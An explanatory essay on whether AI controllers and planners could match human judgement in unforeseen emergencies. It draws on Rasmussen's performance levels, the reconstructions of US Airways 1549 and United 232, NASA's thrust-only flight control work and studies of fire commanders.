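# Whether AI systems can match human judgement in life-threatening emergencies

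## Basic ideas: rules, judgement and unfamiliar emergencies

Pilots, reactor operators and fire crews prepare for emergencies largely by learning procedures, which are sequences of actions planned in advance for foreseen faults. Occasionally a fault occurs that nobody foresaw, and people have survived some of these by working out what to do as the event unfolded. Machines now fly aircraft and drive cars for long stretches without human help, and some run programs that learned their behaviour from data instead of having it written by a programmer. Anyone who proposes an airliner without pilots faces the practical question of whether such machines could also handle emergencies that no procedure covers.

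Rule-following means acting by a procedure that existed before the event, whether written for people or programmed into a machine. Improvised judgement means choosing an action, and sometimes a new goal, when no available procedure fits. Emergencies often require both within a few minutes.

### What makes an emergency hard

Lives are at stake in an emergency, as in other dangerous work, but time is also short, information is partial and actions cannot be undone. *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, a NASA review (Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, 2005), lists complexity, workload and novelty among the difficulties, and notes that crews may struggle even to judge how urgent the situation is. The crew of Swissair Flight 111 could not at first tell whether an odd smell and a small cloud came from a fire or from the normal working of the air conditioning. When an 18-foot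 section of fuselage tore off a Boeing 737 in 1988, the crew had 13 minutes to land. By their own estimate, they completed all or much of 17 checklists, mostly from memory, and one of them had time to consult the emergency checklists only twice.

According to *Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, 2003), procedures generally deal with only one aircraft system rather than the whole situation, and crews practise them twice a year or less.

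In the opening chapter of Klein (1993), *Decision Making in Action*, the psychologists Orasanu and Connolly list eight features of decisions made outside the laboratory, including shifting goals, time stress and problems so poorly structured that the person must "select or invent a way to proceed". They add that acting in small steps usually helps, because an early mistake gives people information for correcting the next step. For example, a doctor can learn from the failure of one drug which disease the patient has. A crew gliding without engines has much less chance to correct its mistakes, because it cannot regain the height it loses by turning towards the wrong airport.

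Some emergencies allow no time for deliberation and don't require it. Paassen (2021) discusses faults that pilots call memory items, such as a runaway trim system (one that keeps pushing the aircraft's nose up or down). The pilot must recognise the pattern and react at once. This skill differs from inventing a plan, and psychologists have standard terms for the distinction.

### Skill, rule and knowledge

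The vocabulary comes from Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied the operators of complex industrial systems. *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) separates three levels of human performance. Skill-based behaviour, such as riding a bicycle, runs without conscious attention. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored procedure, which may come from past success or from somebody else's instructions, such as a recipe. The person often doesn't state the goal, because the situation triggers the rule. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no rule is available. The person then states the goal, considers different plans and tests each against the goal, either by physical trial and error or by reasoning from a mental model of how the system works.

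Rasmussen illustrated all three with a single flow meter. An operator who keeps the needle at a set point is using the reading as a continuous signal. An operator who has learned to recalibrate the meter when it shows a certain reading with the valve closed is using that reading as a sign that triggers an action. If the odd reading persists after recalibration, no stored rule applies, and the operator has to reason about what could be causing it, such as a leak.

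People find this last move hard, partly because they keep looking for a rule. Rasmussen quotes an operator from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, who told Congress that the crew had still been trying to work out which procedure to follow, although the one they needed had not been written.

Improvised judgement belongs at the knowledge level, but Rasmussen stressed that the levels interact. A pilot who has just invented a plan, for example, uses practised skills to carry it out. In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Cummings (2014) applied Rasmussen's levels to flying. Holding a heading is skill-based, looking up the procedure for an engine warning light is rule-based, and the decision to land US Airways Flight 1549 on the Hudson River in 2009 was knowledge-based. She rated computers better than people at holding a steady course but judged them incapable of knowledge-based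 reasoning "for now". In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) still placed machine learning at the skill level, arguing that it could not use context and expectation to fill in missing information. Her evidence came largely from image recognition in cars and hospitals, whereas the systems to be judged now include language models.

Rasmussen's levels are also hard to apply to machines, because they describe how a person arrives at an action and a machine may arrive at the same action by another route. Peter Garrison, a pilot and columnist, argues in FLYING Magazine's *Pilotless* that a trained system would have encountered an ash-choked engine or a burning wing thousands of times in simulation before it encountered one in the air. A knowledge-level problem for a captain who faces it once might then be close to a skill-level one for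 the program. The argument covers only emergencies that somebody thought to simulate.

### How a controller learns

A learned controller is a program that learns to steer a machine by training on data or in simulation. Training by imitation starts with recordings of a competent person. Each example pairs what the sensors registered at one moment, *x*, with what the expert did, *y*, and the training procedure adjusts a function *f* until *f*(*x*) is close to *y* across the examples. This is a form of supervised learning, the setting in which *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) analyses how learned parts of robots go wrong. The recordings usually don't include the expert's reasons for each action.

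Reinforcement learning can work without the expert. The controller acts, normally in a simulator, and a formula written by the designers gives each moment a score, called the reward. Over many attempts, training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The aim is to find the policy (the mapping from observations to actions) with the highest expected total reward, E[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₜ], often with less weight on later rewards.

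Designers have to put their idea of success into that formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Design for Aircraft Recovery from Loss-of-Control Scenario* (Sayyed, Konar and Sinha, 2026) describes a controller meant to recover an aircraft from a spin. Its reward first penalises fast rotation, then favours steady, balanced flight. These quantities are proxies for survival, and they work well as long as improving them also makes survival more likely. Finding a good formula takes some experimentation. *An Aircraft Upset Recovery System with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes several reward schemes for a simulated jet trainer, with the manufacturer's experts judging the resulting manoeuvres.

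Both methods depend on the training distribution, which is the range of situations in the training examples and how often each one occurs. *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) specifies one exactly. Some simulated flights had no fault. In others, a single actuator, the device that moves a control surface, stuck at the start or at a random moment in one of five positions (0, ±0.25 or ±0.5 on a numerical scale of deflection). An actuator stuck at 0.4 therefore falls between the trained values, and two actuators stuck at once are outside the training distribution.

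Engineers call a situation out-of-distribution when it is absent from the training distribution or extremely rare in it. Sinha and colleagues note that the field has no agreed precise definition. They add that a learned model may fail on a rare input even when the world has not changed, because a finite set of examples represented that input poorly. Some changes do not matter to a robot's task. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) proposes detectors that should ignore new lighting but respond to a new density of obstacles, since only the obstacles affect the task. Designers can widen the training distribution by randomly varying physical properties in simulation, a technique called domain randomization, but they still choose which properties to vary.

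### Three machines called AI

Claims about what "AI" can do in an emergency often conflate three kinds of system. In a hand-programmed autopilot, engineers write the control laws themselves, using a model of the aircraft. Aerospace America reported soon after the Lion Air crash of 2018 that such systems fly airliners well until something unexpected happens, at which point a pilot takes over. Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford University objected in the same article that the pilot may not know how to recover either. His group computes decisions in advance over hundreds of millions of modelled outcomes, including sensor failures. If the airspeed reading drops from 200 knots to zero in a second, for example, the system treats it as a probable instrument fault. This approach is far more flexible than a checklist, but it is still rule-following on a very large scale, because the strategy is computed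 before take-off.

Like the autopilot, a learned controller moves the control surfaces many times a second, but its behaviour comes from training. That behaviour may stay fixed once the controller is in service, or the designers may add online adaptation, which changes it during operation in response to the latest sensor readings.

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text. As a planner, it reads a description of the situation and decides what to do next, responding in words or through software tools. It normally leaves second-by-second steering to something else. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 such models in the role of monitoring pilot. They read instruments and set fuel selectors, pumps and magnetos in a simulated cockpit, while another pilot was assumed to be flying. The 73 tasks came from the emergency procedures of two light aircraft,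 and the models worked without the handbook text. The best model met every goal with no safety violation in 72.6 per cent of runs. Across all the models, two thirds of the failed runs achieved the essential outcome but left some other required item undone.

That tests performance from memory at Rasmussen's rule level. An ingenious solution that omitted a required switch setting would fail. The result is also little evidence of whether a learned controller can hold a damaged aircraft level. A controller that can do so may still be unable to compare a river with a motorway as a place to land.

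### Three degrees of novelty

An emergency is unfamiliar only in comparison with what a particular agent has experienced or modelled, as Chadwick, Chao and colleagues observe of novelty in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023). An invented example is a small single-engine passenger jet flown by a learned controller whose training is known. The controller practised engine stoppages in simulation at heights from 3,000 to 10,000 feet above the ground, always with a runway in gliding range, and earned its reward by touching down on that runway. The jet glides 17.25 metres forward for every metre of height it loses, or 9 metres in its landing configuration. Both ratios come from *Flight Trajectory Planning for Fixed-Wing Aircraft in Loss of Thrust Emergencies* (2017), which simulated engine-out approaches to New York's LaGuardia airport.

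An emergency can be unfamiliar only because a known kind of fault occurs with a number outside the range covered in training. For example, an aircraft's engine stops at 1,500 feet, with a runway 5 kilometres straight ahead. Gliding the first 3 kilometres uses about 570 feet of height, and the last 2, in the landing configuration, use about 730. That leaves 200 feet to spare before allowing for any turn or headwind.

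Such a change can still be fatal. Chadwick and colleagues class it as a trivial novelty when a missile flies 51 kilometres and an agent's model allows 50. But in their simulated combat scenario, a longer missile range gets the agent's jet shot down, and the agent keeps sending more aircraft, which are also destroyed, because it does not recognise that anything has changed.

An emergency can also involve a new kind of fault. Suppose the engine fails at 4,000 feet, well inside the trained range, but this time it breaks apart. Debris bends the tail so that a command to roll left also pushes the nose down. No training example included an engine failure that changes how the controls work. The engine instruments may read the same as they would after a simple stoppage, but the right response is different.

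Sinha and colleagues use terms that help distinguish the bent tail from the failure at 1,500 feet. In the failure at 1,500 feet, the inputs had shifted but the correct response to each input had not, which is roughly what statisticians call covariate shift. With the bent tail, the relation between input and correct response has changed, which is called concept shift. Whoever is flying has to find out how the aircraft now behaves, probably by making a small change and watching the result.

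Some emergencies require a change of goal. For example, a jet's engine might stop at 4,000 feet, 30 kilometres from the nearest runway. The jet still handles normally, but it can glide only 21 kilometres in still air, so no sequence of commands will get it to the runway. A controller rewarded for getting close to the runway may glide towards it anyway and come down on whatever lies 21 kilometres along that line. A good pilot would give up on the runway early and use the remaining height to find a field or a stretch of water, while considering the people on the ground.

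Whether this counts as a change of goal depends partly on how the designers specified the goal. If they had managed to reward survival, with the runway as one means to it, landing in a field would be a new plan for the same goal. Orasanu and Connolly describe people similarly. A fire commander's goal may shift from protecting property to saving lives, and larger goals often guide such shifts. But survival is hard to score second by second, so designers use substitutes such as runways and rotation rates.

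Experiments can easily leave this degree out. The designers of the stuck-actuator training limited the actuators to moderate positions so that the aircraft could always still fly its assigned path. Chadwick and colleagues use an eight-level hierarchy from a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. One level covers new goals, but these are the goals of other agents. The tested agent keeps its own goals, because changing them would defeat the purpose of the experiment.

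An older scale, which Hollnagel (2008) credits to Westrum, classes threats as regular, irregular or unexampled, according to how well an organisation could have imagined and prepared for them. Apollo 13 is its example of an irregular threat, which can be imagined but still requires improvisation. Having no runway within reach is also easy to imagine, but it is the most demanding degree of novelty for a controller whose only goal is to reach a runway.

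### Ability, reliability and proof

Whether AI can match human judgement in an unfamiliar emergency may depend on how unfamiliar the emergency is and on the type of AI system.

Another question is whether people handle unfamiliar emergencies reliably, since famous rescues can make human judgement look better than it is. Burian and colleagues reviewed 107 reports of emergencies and abnormal situations in aviation. Of the 22 textbook cases, which involved a practised fault and a good checklist, 19 went well, compared with only 6 of the other 85. The gap is very wide, but these figures don't give a failure rate for crews, because people choose whether to file such reports and the problems included poor checklists and mistakes by others.

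Another question is whether anyone could show beforehand that a machine can handle an unfamiliar emergency. Aerospace America described validation in rare cases as arguably the largest obstacle to giving software complete control of a passenger aircraft, since regulators would need grounds to expect the right decision in a situation that might never have occurred. Software that outperformed most crews in simulation might not give regulators those grounds, because simulations include only failures that someone thought of or that a model could generate.

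## Two air accidents reconstructed with computers

Investigators and engineers have rerun parts of two airline accidents on computers: US Airways Flight 1549, which landed on the Hudson River in 2009, and United Airlines Flight 232, which crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989. Both crews faced a situation that no procedure fitted, and most of the people on board survived. The reruns give some idea of what a machine, or another pilot, could have done with the same aircraft.

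### Flight 1549 and its checklist

On 15 January 2009 an Airbus A320 with 155 people on board hit a flock of Canada geese at about 2,800 feet, less than two minutes after taking off from New York's LaGuardia airport. Both engines lost almost all their thrust. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, reconstructed the flight almost second by second in *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010). The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, took the controls from the first officer 12 seconds after the strike and called for the checklist five seconds later.

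Airbus had written that three-page checklist for failures above 20,000 feet, where its aircraft spend most of their time, and had never considered a low-altitude version. The first officer began reading it about 40 seconds after the strike. An early step was to fly at 300 knots so that the rush of air would help restart the engines, but the crew could not do this. The aircraft never exceeded 214 knots after the strike and was too low to dive for more speed. The crew completed nine of the 15 steps in Part 1, according to *Airbus SAS A320-214, US Airways Flight 1549, N106US* by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. They never reached Part 2 or the instructions for landing on water, which were in Part 3.

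About ten seconds after the bird strike, the captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine that supplies electricity, on his own initiative. This was the crew's most useful departure from the checklist, which listed it as the eleventh step, a point they never reached. The NTSB concluded that starting it early improved the outcome because it kept the electricity on and preserved the flight computers' protection against a stall. The first officer, following the checklist, lost 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart engines that were beyond recovery, because he did not know how badly the geese had damaged them.

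### Choosing the river

The captain first planned to return to LaGuardia, and radioed this about 22 seconds after the strike. About a minute after the strike, the controller offered him a runway there, but he replied that they were unable to reach it and might end up in the Hudson. He then asked about Teterboro airport in New Jersey, but gave up on it about half a minute later. He had considered the river for more than a minute before he committed to it.

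He later told investigators that turning towards LaGuardia would have been an "irrevocable choice", because an aircraft that fell short would have had nowhere else to land. Before committing to a runway, he wanted to be sure that he could reach it, line up with it, stay on it and touch down gently enough to keep the landing gear intact. The Hudson's length and width made most of those conditions easier to meet. The NTSB added that a direct return would have taken the aircraft over Manhattan, putting people on the ground at risk.

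The emergency was therefore unfamiliar in two ways. Losing both engines was a known fault, but it happened at an altitude that neither the checklist nor the airline's training covered. The pilots also had to switch from trying to reach a runway to trying to survive a landing on water, which they had learned about only in a classroom because the simulators could not reproduce it.

The pilots chose their landing place better than they controlled their airspeed. The captain thought he was holding the best gliding speed, but the flight recorder shows that the aircraft was slower for most of the descent. In the last 200 feet it was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that leaves a proper margin above a stall. It hit the water while descending at 13 feet per second, whereas the ditching standard assumed 3.5. The NTSB attributed the low speed partly to stress and workload, and noted that ground-proximity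 alarms had suppressed the low-speed warning. Autopilots hold a set speed well, so an ordinary one might have controlled airspeed better than the captain did.

### The investigators' simulator runs

In April 2009 the investigators asked pilots to fly the accident again in Airbus simulators in Toulouse. The pilots knew what was going to happen. In 20 runs they tried to reach an airport from a point just before the engines failed. The investigators discarded five runs because of poor data or malfunctions. In eight of the remaining 15, the pilot turned at once and landed successfully: five of seven attempts at LaGuardia's runway 13, two of six at its runway 22, and one of two at Teterboro.

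The investigators also tried one run with a 35-second delay before the turn, to allow for the time a real crew would need to recognise the failure and choose a course of action. That run failed, but a single failure is little evidence of exactly when a return became impossible. Pilots who had advance warning and turned at once still missed the runway almost half the time, which is stronger evidence of the risk of turning back. Around LaGuardia, a miss could have meant crashing into a city.

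Another set of runs tested the water landing. The pilots aimed to meet the river at an angle of half a degree, in line with the ditching standard. In 11 of 12 usable runs, they came down at 1.5 to 3.6 degrees. The exception was an Airbus test pilot who levelled off a few feet above the water and let the aircraft slow down. Flight 1549 had touched down at 3.4 degrees, so its captain did about as well as most of the pilots who had been able to prepare.

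### How a computer plans a glide

Saswata Paul and colleagues at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute later asked whether software could have found a runway in time. The planner in *Flight Trajectory Planning for Fixed-Wing Aircraft in Loss of Thrust Emergencies* is written by hand rather than trained on examples. It represents the damaged aircraft with a few geometric quantities.

The most important value is the baseline glide ratio, *g*₀, which applies to straight flight with flaps and wheels up. The program estimates it by dividing the distance covered over a few seconds by the height lost, and accepts the result only if the aircraft descended steadily for the previous ten seconds. Wind, damage and any remaining thrust affect the measured ratio, so the program can allow for them without identifying them separately.

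Turning makes the glide steeper. When an aircraft banks at an angle θ, only part of its lift points upwards, and the glide ratio falls to

*g*(θ) = *g*₀ cos θ.

An aircraft in a steeper bank therefore loses more height for every foot it travels, but it also turns much more tightly, so it travels a shorter distance during the turn. The table shows the result for an A320 at 225 knots with a baseline glide ratio of 17.25:1. The glide ratios and turn radii come from Paul and colleagues. The last column is calculated from them by dividing the length of a half-circle, π*r*, by the glide ratio.

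| Bank angle | Glide ratio | Turn radius (feet) | Height lost in a half-circle (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 16.21:1 | 12,319 | about 2,390 |
| 30° | 14.92:1 | 7,766 | about 1,640 |
| 45° | 12.19:1 | 4,484 | about 1,160 |

For each runway and bank angle, the program finds the shortest route made up of a turn, a straight line and another turn, then calculates how high the aircraft would be at the end. It rejects any route that ends below runway level. If the aircraft would arrive too high, the program adds full circles or a longer final approach to lose the extra height. It calculates the longer final approach using the landing-configuration glide ratio of 9:1.

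Finally, it ranks the routes on six equally weighted measures, including average height, total length and how steeply the aircraft banks near the ground. This formula is a simple way to represent a pilot's caution, but it does not account for people on the ground.

### Twenty-eight seconds

Flight 1549 climbed briefly after the strike, to about 3,060 feet according to the FAA. At a glide ratio of 17.25:1, it could have glided 3,060 × 17.25 ≈ 52,800 feet in a straight line from that height, or about 8.7 nautical miles. LaGuardia was only about 4.5 miles away when the geese struck, but turning back would have used much of the available height. A half-circle at 30 degrees of bank would have left enough for about 4 nautical miles of straight flight, and one at 45 degrees enough for about 5.4. The final approach would have reduced both figures. The aircraft was also flying away from the airport,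 and at 190 knots each second of delay added about 320 feet to the journey back.

The planner's results also show how little time there was to turn back. Paul and colleagues measured time from when the captain said "birds", about a second before the strike. With a glide ratio of 17.25:1, the program could still reach two LaGuardia runways after 24 seconds. After 28 seconds it could reach only runway 13, and only with a 45-degree bank. At the next check, at 32 seconds, it could reach neither. The left engine was still producing some power, so the researchers also tried a ratio of 19:1, which extended the limit to 36 seconds. By the time the first officer began reading the checklist, at 40 seconds, the program could find no route to LaGuardia with either ratio.

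Paul and colleagues conclude that with this information, the crew could have avoided the river. The timeline partly supports this claim, because the captain announced a return to LaGuardia just 23 seconds after he said "birds". A display might have shown him the one usable runway and the required bank angle just in time. He would then have had to trust it immediately and make a steep turn without engines at about 3,000 feet, with almost no margin for error.

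The result also depends on information that the crew did not have. The researchers told the program that the engines had failed and gave it a glide ratio from a published estimate or a simulator. In flight, the program could not have measured that ratio much before 26 seconds, because the aircraft kept climbing for about 16 seconds and the method needs ten seconds of descent. For most of the useful period, it would have relied on a stored value. The height data may also overstate the aircraft's altitude. The researchers' corrected figures put its peak at 3,352 feet, about 290 feet above the FAA's figure, and the extra height adds roughly 0.8 nautical miles of straight glide.

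The crew, however, had to find out whether the engines would recover. More than a minute after the strike, the captain thought the left one was "coming back up a little bit". He had to weigh the chance of recovery while the aircraft was losing the ability to reach a runway.

The planner could not change its goal from a runway to the river. Its only destinations were runways, and when it could reach none of them, it reported failure. The researchers called the Hudson a very reasonable alternative but left rivers, lakes and highways to future work. The program also found no route to Teterboro, but the researchers had landed there in their own simulator trials, so its failure did not prove that no route existed.

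Newer planners take more into account. *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (2026) describes a search that also tries to reduce risk to people on the ground, and *Plan-and-Avoid* (2026) adds coordination with other aircraft. Both look for a path to a destination that the program already has. *Characterization and Analysis of Emergency Landing Flight Envelopes with Graded Safety Specifications* (2026) cautiously estimates which safe sites are within reach by treating the landing as a contest between the pilot or autopilot and an imagined opponent who controls the gusts. Somebody still has to define what counts as a safe site, including whether a river does.

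*Illinois Researchers Creating Advanced Autopilot to Mimic the "Sully Factor"* (2020), from the Grainger College of Engineering, describes plans by researchers at the University of Illinois and Georgia Tech for an autopilot that could also change the goal of a flight. It would check whether the current goal still made sense and, if not, could choose another, such as landing somewhere other than an airport. The design would combine cameras and maps with adaptive control, which adjusts its commands when an aircraft stops responding as expected. NASA and the US Air Force had already tested the adaptive control on aircraft, but the article reports no results for the part that would choose a new goal.

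Naira Hovakimyan, one of the researchers, says in the article that Sullenberger needed 32 seconds to understand the failure and decide to land on the river. The cockpit recording does not support that figure. He reported the loss of both engines after about 22 seconds and first mentioned the Hudson after about a minute. A machine might well recognise a double engine failure faster than he did. But he spent much of his remaining time finding out which options were still open, and a faster computer would not necessarily have shortened the wait to see whether an engine would recover.

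### Flight 232: steering with the engines

The crew of United Flight 232 had much more time but far less control of their aircraft. On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of their DC-10 broke apart at 37,000 feet. According to the NTSB's *United Airlines Flight 232* (1990), the failure disabled all three hydraulic systems, and about a minute later none of the surfaces that steer the aircraft would move under power. The manufacturer, the airline and the FAA had all considered such a loss too unlikely to need a procedure. The fault was of a new kind because it changed what the controls did.

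As the aircraft rolled to the right, Captain Al Haynes reduced thrust on the left engine, and the wings began to level. Dennis Fitch, an off-duty instructor travelling as a passenger, offered to help. Haynes first sent him to look at the wings and then gave him the throttles. Fitch worked one with each hand, because the damaged aircraft kept pulling to the right and needed different thrust on each side.

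Unequal thrust swings the nose to one side, which makes the aircraft roll and then turn. Controlling height with thrust is harder. With its control surfaces fixed, an aircraft tends to return to one particular speed. If it slows down, it loses lift, sinks and gathers speed. It then has too much lift, so it climbs and slows down again. Engineers call this cycle the phugoid, and in a large jet it lasts about a minute.

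Small, well-timed changes in thrust can damp the motion, but on Flight 232 a manoeuvre could take 20 to 40 seconds to have its full effect. Pilots' habits also make the task harder. *Touchdown*, a NASA history (Tucker, 1999), explains that a pilot who sees the nose rise towards a stall will instinctively push the throttles forward, when the aircraft needs less thrust.

The crew kept the aircraft in the air for 44 minutes after the engine failed. Near Sioux City they were lined up with a closed 6,600-foot runway instead of the almost 9,000-foot one the controller had intended. Left turns were so difficult that the captain stayed with the shorter runway. The aircraft arrived at about 215 knots, sinking at 1,620 feet per minute, and its right wing dropped just before touchdown. It broke up and caught fire. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived. Another passenger died 31 days later, and the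 official count lists them as seriously injured.

After the accident, the NTSB programmed a DC-10 simulator with the aircraft's behaviour, checked it against the flight recorder and asked airline captains, instructors and test pilots to fly it. The pilots could usually control speed, direction, touchdown point or rate of descent separately, but controlling them all at once was virtually impossible. The investigators called a landing at a chosen point and speed "a highly random event" and decided that training would not help. They concluded that nobody could have landed the aircraft successfully on a runway, and that the crew had "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations".

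The crew improvised a way of steering that saved many lives, but they could not make it reliable. They also had 44 minutes to correct early mistakes, whereas the pilots of Flight 1549 had about three and a half.

### From improvisation to autopilot

Bill Burcham, an engineer at NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center, read about the Sioux City crash that summer and sketched a possible solution on a cocktail napkin. If people could steer an aircraft with its engines, a computer might do it precisely enough to land. Burcham, Maine and colleagues describe the version they built for the MD-11, a successor to the DC-10, in *Development and Flight Test of an Augmented Thrust-Only Flight Control System* (1996).

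The pilot sets the angle of climb or descent with a thumbwheel and the direction of flight with a knob. The computer compares these commands with the sensor measurements and adjusts the engines to correct any difference. It changes the thrust of both wing engines together to climb or descend, and by different amounts to turn. It also responds to how fast the nose is rising or swinging, to damp the oscillations before they grow. According to Tucker, a computer could make these small corrections 40 times a second, while a pilot had less than a 50% chance of adjusting the thrust at the right point in a cycle.

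The work began with an F-15 fighter. In the simulator, Burcham and others had learned to land by moving the throttles by hand, but when the test pilot Gordon Fullerton first tried to steer a real F-15 this way in 1991, it rolled and pitched unpredictably. The simulator had modelled two identical engines, but one of the real ones responded sooner than the other. The simulator also left out an effect of the air intakes, which briefly pushed the nose up when the pilot reduced power. In normal flight the control surfaces correct such effects so easily that nobody notices them, so a good model of a working F-15 was a poor guide to one without its usual controls.

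The team added these effects to the simulator, but it still did not fully match the aircraft. They went ahead with the automatic system, hoping that sensor feedback would compensate for what the model lacked. The system improved control from the start, and after further adjustments Fullerton landed the F-15 with it in April 1993. Kolano wrote in FlightGlobal that the test team had judged a safe landing with manual throttles unlikely. On 29 August 1995, Fullerton landed an MD-11 with the automatic system, touching down gently on the centreline while descending at 4 feet per second.

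The MD-11 system needed only new software in existing computers. Burcham and colleagues report three landings without the normal flight controls, including some in which the system followed the airport's radio beam and the pilot did not touch the controls. Pilots of various aircraft who moved the throttles by hand could hold the flight path to within a few degrees. Tucker reports that the computer held it to within a few tenths of a degree in early tests of the MD-11 system. Haynes tried an early version in a Boeing 720 simulator and landed safely on his first attempt.

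This was a much better result than manual flying had achieved in the DC-10 simulator, but the conditions were easier. The test aircraft were undamaged, whereas Flight 232 had lost parts of its tail and constantly pulled to one side. The MD-11 team switched off all three hydraulic systems only at altitude, not for the landings. The engineers also knew which failure they had to solve and had years to work on it.

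Over those years, engineers turned an improvised technique into handwritten control laws, which a computer could then carry out more accurately than the people who had invented the technique in an emergency. On a smaller scale, after Flight 1549 the NTSB recommended that manufacturers write a checklist for double engine failures at low altitude. People can therefore turn some improvised judgement into rules afterwards. This makes the next similar emergency easier for a machine to handle, but it does not show that a machine could have found the solution during the first one.

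### Hindsight and famous rescues

Anyone who reruns these accidents already knows how they ended. For Flight 1549, they know that the engines would not recover and that the aircraft would stay in one piece on the water. The good outcome was also partly luck. The FAA notes that the first ferry arrived within three minutes and that the aircraft carried slides that doubled as rafts, although the route did not require them. The captain could have made the same decision on a foggy night and lost many passengers.

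Famous rescues are also a poor sample of human improvisation. NASA's engineers looked for accidents like Flight 232 and found several, some of which Tucker describes. In 1975 the crew of a US Air Force transport evacuating children from Saigon lost hydraulic power to the tail and tried to control pitch with the throttles. They could not stop the phugoid on the approach and crash-landed in a rice paddy, where 138 of the 314 passengers died. In 1985 a Japan Airlines jet flew for about half an hour after losing all its hydraulics and then hit a mountain, killing 520 people. The damage differed in each case, so these crews were not necessarily less skilled than the one at Sioux City. But Flight 232 alone gives far too favourable a picture of human ability.

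Two accidents also cannot give a success rate, because only one crew faced each of them and the pilots in the later simulator trials knew what was coming. None of the reruns tested a machine on the whole problem, from recognising the failure to choosing where to land. A fair comparison would require many crews and the machine to face the same failure without warning.

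## Studies of how people perform in emergencies

A machine that replaced pilots would replace ordinary crews as well as exceptional ones like those of Flights 1549 and 232. Psychologists have studied how experienced people usually perform by interviewing fire commanders about difficult incidents and putting airline pilots through simulated emergencies.

### Recognition on the fireground

In 1985 the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues set out to learn how fire commanders choose between options under extreme time pressure. According to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), the fire chief in the first interview told Klein that he didn't make decisions and just followed protocol.

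For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience. Each officer described a demanding incident from start to finish. The interviewers then went back over it, looking for moments when at least two courses of action were possible. They found 156 of these decision points in 32 incidents. Often the officer could not think of any alternative to what he had done, and the interviewers had to suggest one that a novice might have tried.

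At 127 of the 156 decision points, the commander recognised the situation as a familiar type and did what usually worked. Commanders compared options at 18 points and had to devise a new one at 11. About 78 per cent of the decisions took less than a minute.

The team built the recognition-primed decision model from these results. A commander notices cues, such as the colour of the smoke, and matches them to a type of situation seen many times before. The commander then knows what to expect and which action normally works. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out that action and adjusts it if something seems likely to go wrong. The model's central claim, according to Gary Klein's website, is that experienced people can come up with a plausible option on the first try.

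Recognising familiar patterns also helps people notice when something does not fit. One firefighter led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was very hot but strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing what was wrong, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues inferred he had noticed that the heat, the quiet and the water's weak effect did not match the usual pattern.

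In Rasmussen's terms, most of this is rule-based behaviour, although few of the rules would be much use in a manual. A manual can include the rule that a crew should leave when the roof is about to collapse, but people learn to recognise an imminent collapse from experience of many fires. Learned controllers also acquire links between cues and actions from many examples, so this part of human expertise may be easier for a machine to match than the 11 decisions that commanders had to construct.

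The interviews are limited as evidence because they relied on memory and the researchers had to infer many of the decision points. The researchers did not formally test whether different coders would classify a decision the same way. They focused on how commanders decided rather than on the quality of the decisions, and they found errors of judgement in some incidents.

### The escape fire at Mann Gulch

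On 5 August 1949 a wildfire in Mann Gulch, Montana, overran 16 firefighters, and 13 of them died. Most were smokejumpers, who reach remote fires by parachute. In *Mann Gulch Fire*, Rothermel (1993) reconstructed their last 20 minutes from survivors' accounts, the terrain and mathematical models of how fire spreads, so the times and speeds are estimates.

The foreman, Wagner Dodge, was leading the crew down towards the Missouri River when they saw that the fire had jumped ahead and blocked the way. They turned back up the gulch at about 5:45 p.m. Eight minutes later, Dodge told them to drop their heavy tools. The trees were thinning into dry grass, where the fire would speed up to at least 600 feet a minute. The crew were covering about 360 feet a minute on the steep, rocky slope.

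At about 5:55, with the flames some 50 yards behind him, Dodge stopped and set fire to the grass in front of him, which burned off the fuel before the main fire could reach it. He lay down in the burnt area and survived as the main fire passed around him. He reportedly told the inquiry that he had never heard of anyone lighting such a fire and that it had seemed logical.

Dodge had stopped trying to outrun the fire and made himself a place to survive it. This is close to a change of goal, and he managed it with less than a minute to spare. He urged the others to join him, but nobody did. One man reportedly said, "To hell with that, I'm getting out of here!" Robert Sallee and Walter Rumsey thought Dodge's fire was meant to shield them from the main one. They ran up beside it and escaped through a crevice in the rocks at the top of the slope.

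The US Forest Service's *Board of Review of Mann Gulch Fire* (1949) examined whether Dodge had made every possible effort to get his men to follow him, and whether he should have foreseen the danger earlier and taken them straight to the river. In *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (1993), the organisational theorist Karl Weick treats the crew's refusal to follow Dodge as the final stage of a gradual loss of shared understanding and structure. The men also had very little time to accept that walking into one fire could save them from another. Rothermel estimates that they paused for no more than 15 seconds.

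Rothermel compares Mann Gulch with the Butte fire of 1985 in Idaho, where 73 firefighters survived a more intense blaze, mostly without injury. Nobody ran. They lay in reflective shelters, as they had trained to do, on ground that crews had cleared beforehand. Investigators estimated that at least 60 would have died without the shelters and clearings. The Butte crews belonged to a large organisation that had been fighting the fire for some time, whereas Dodge's crew had only just arrived. Even so, the comparison suggests that preparation can protect a whole crew in a way that one person's invention may not.

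### Surprise in the simulator

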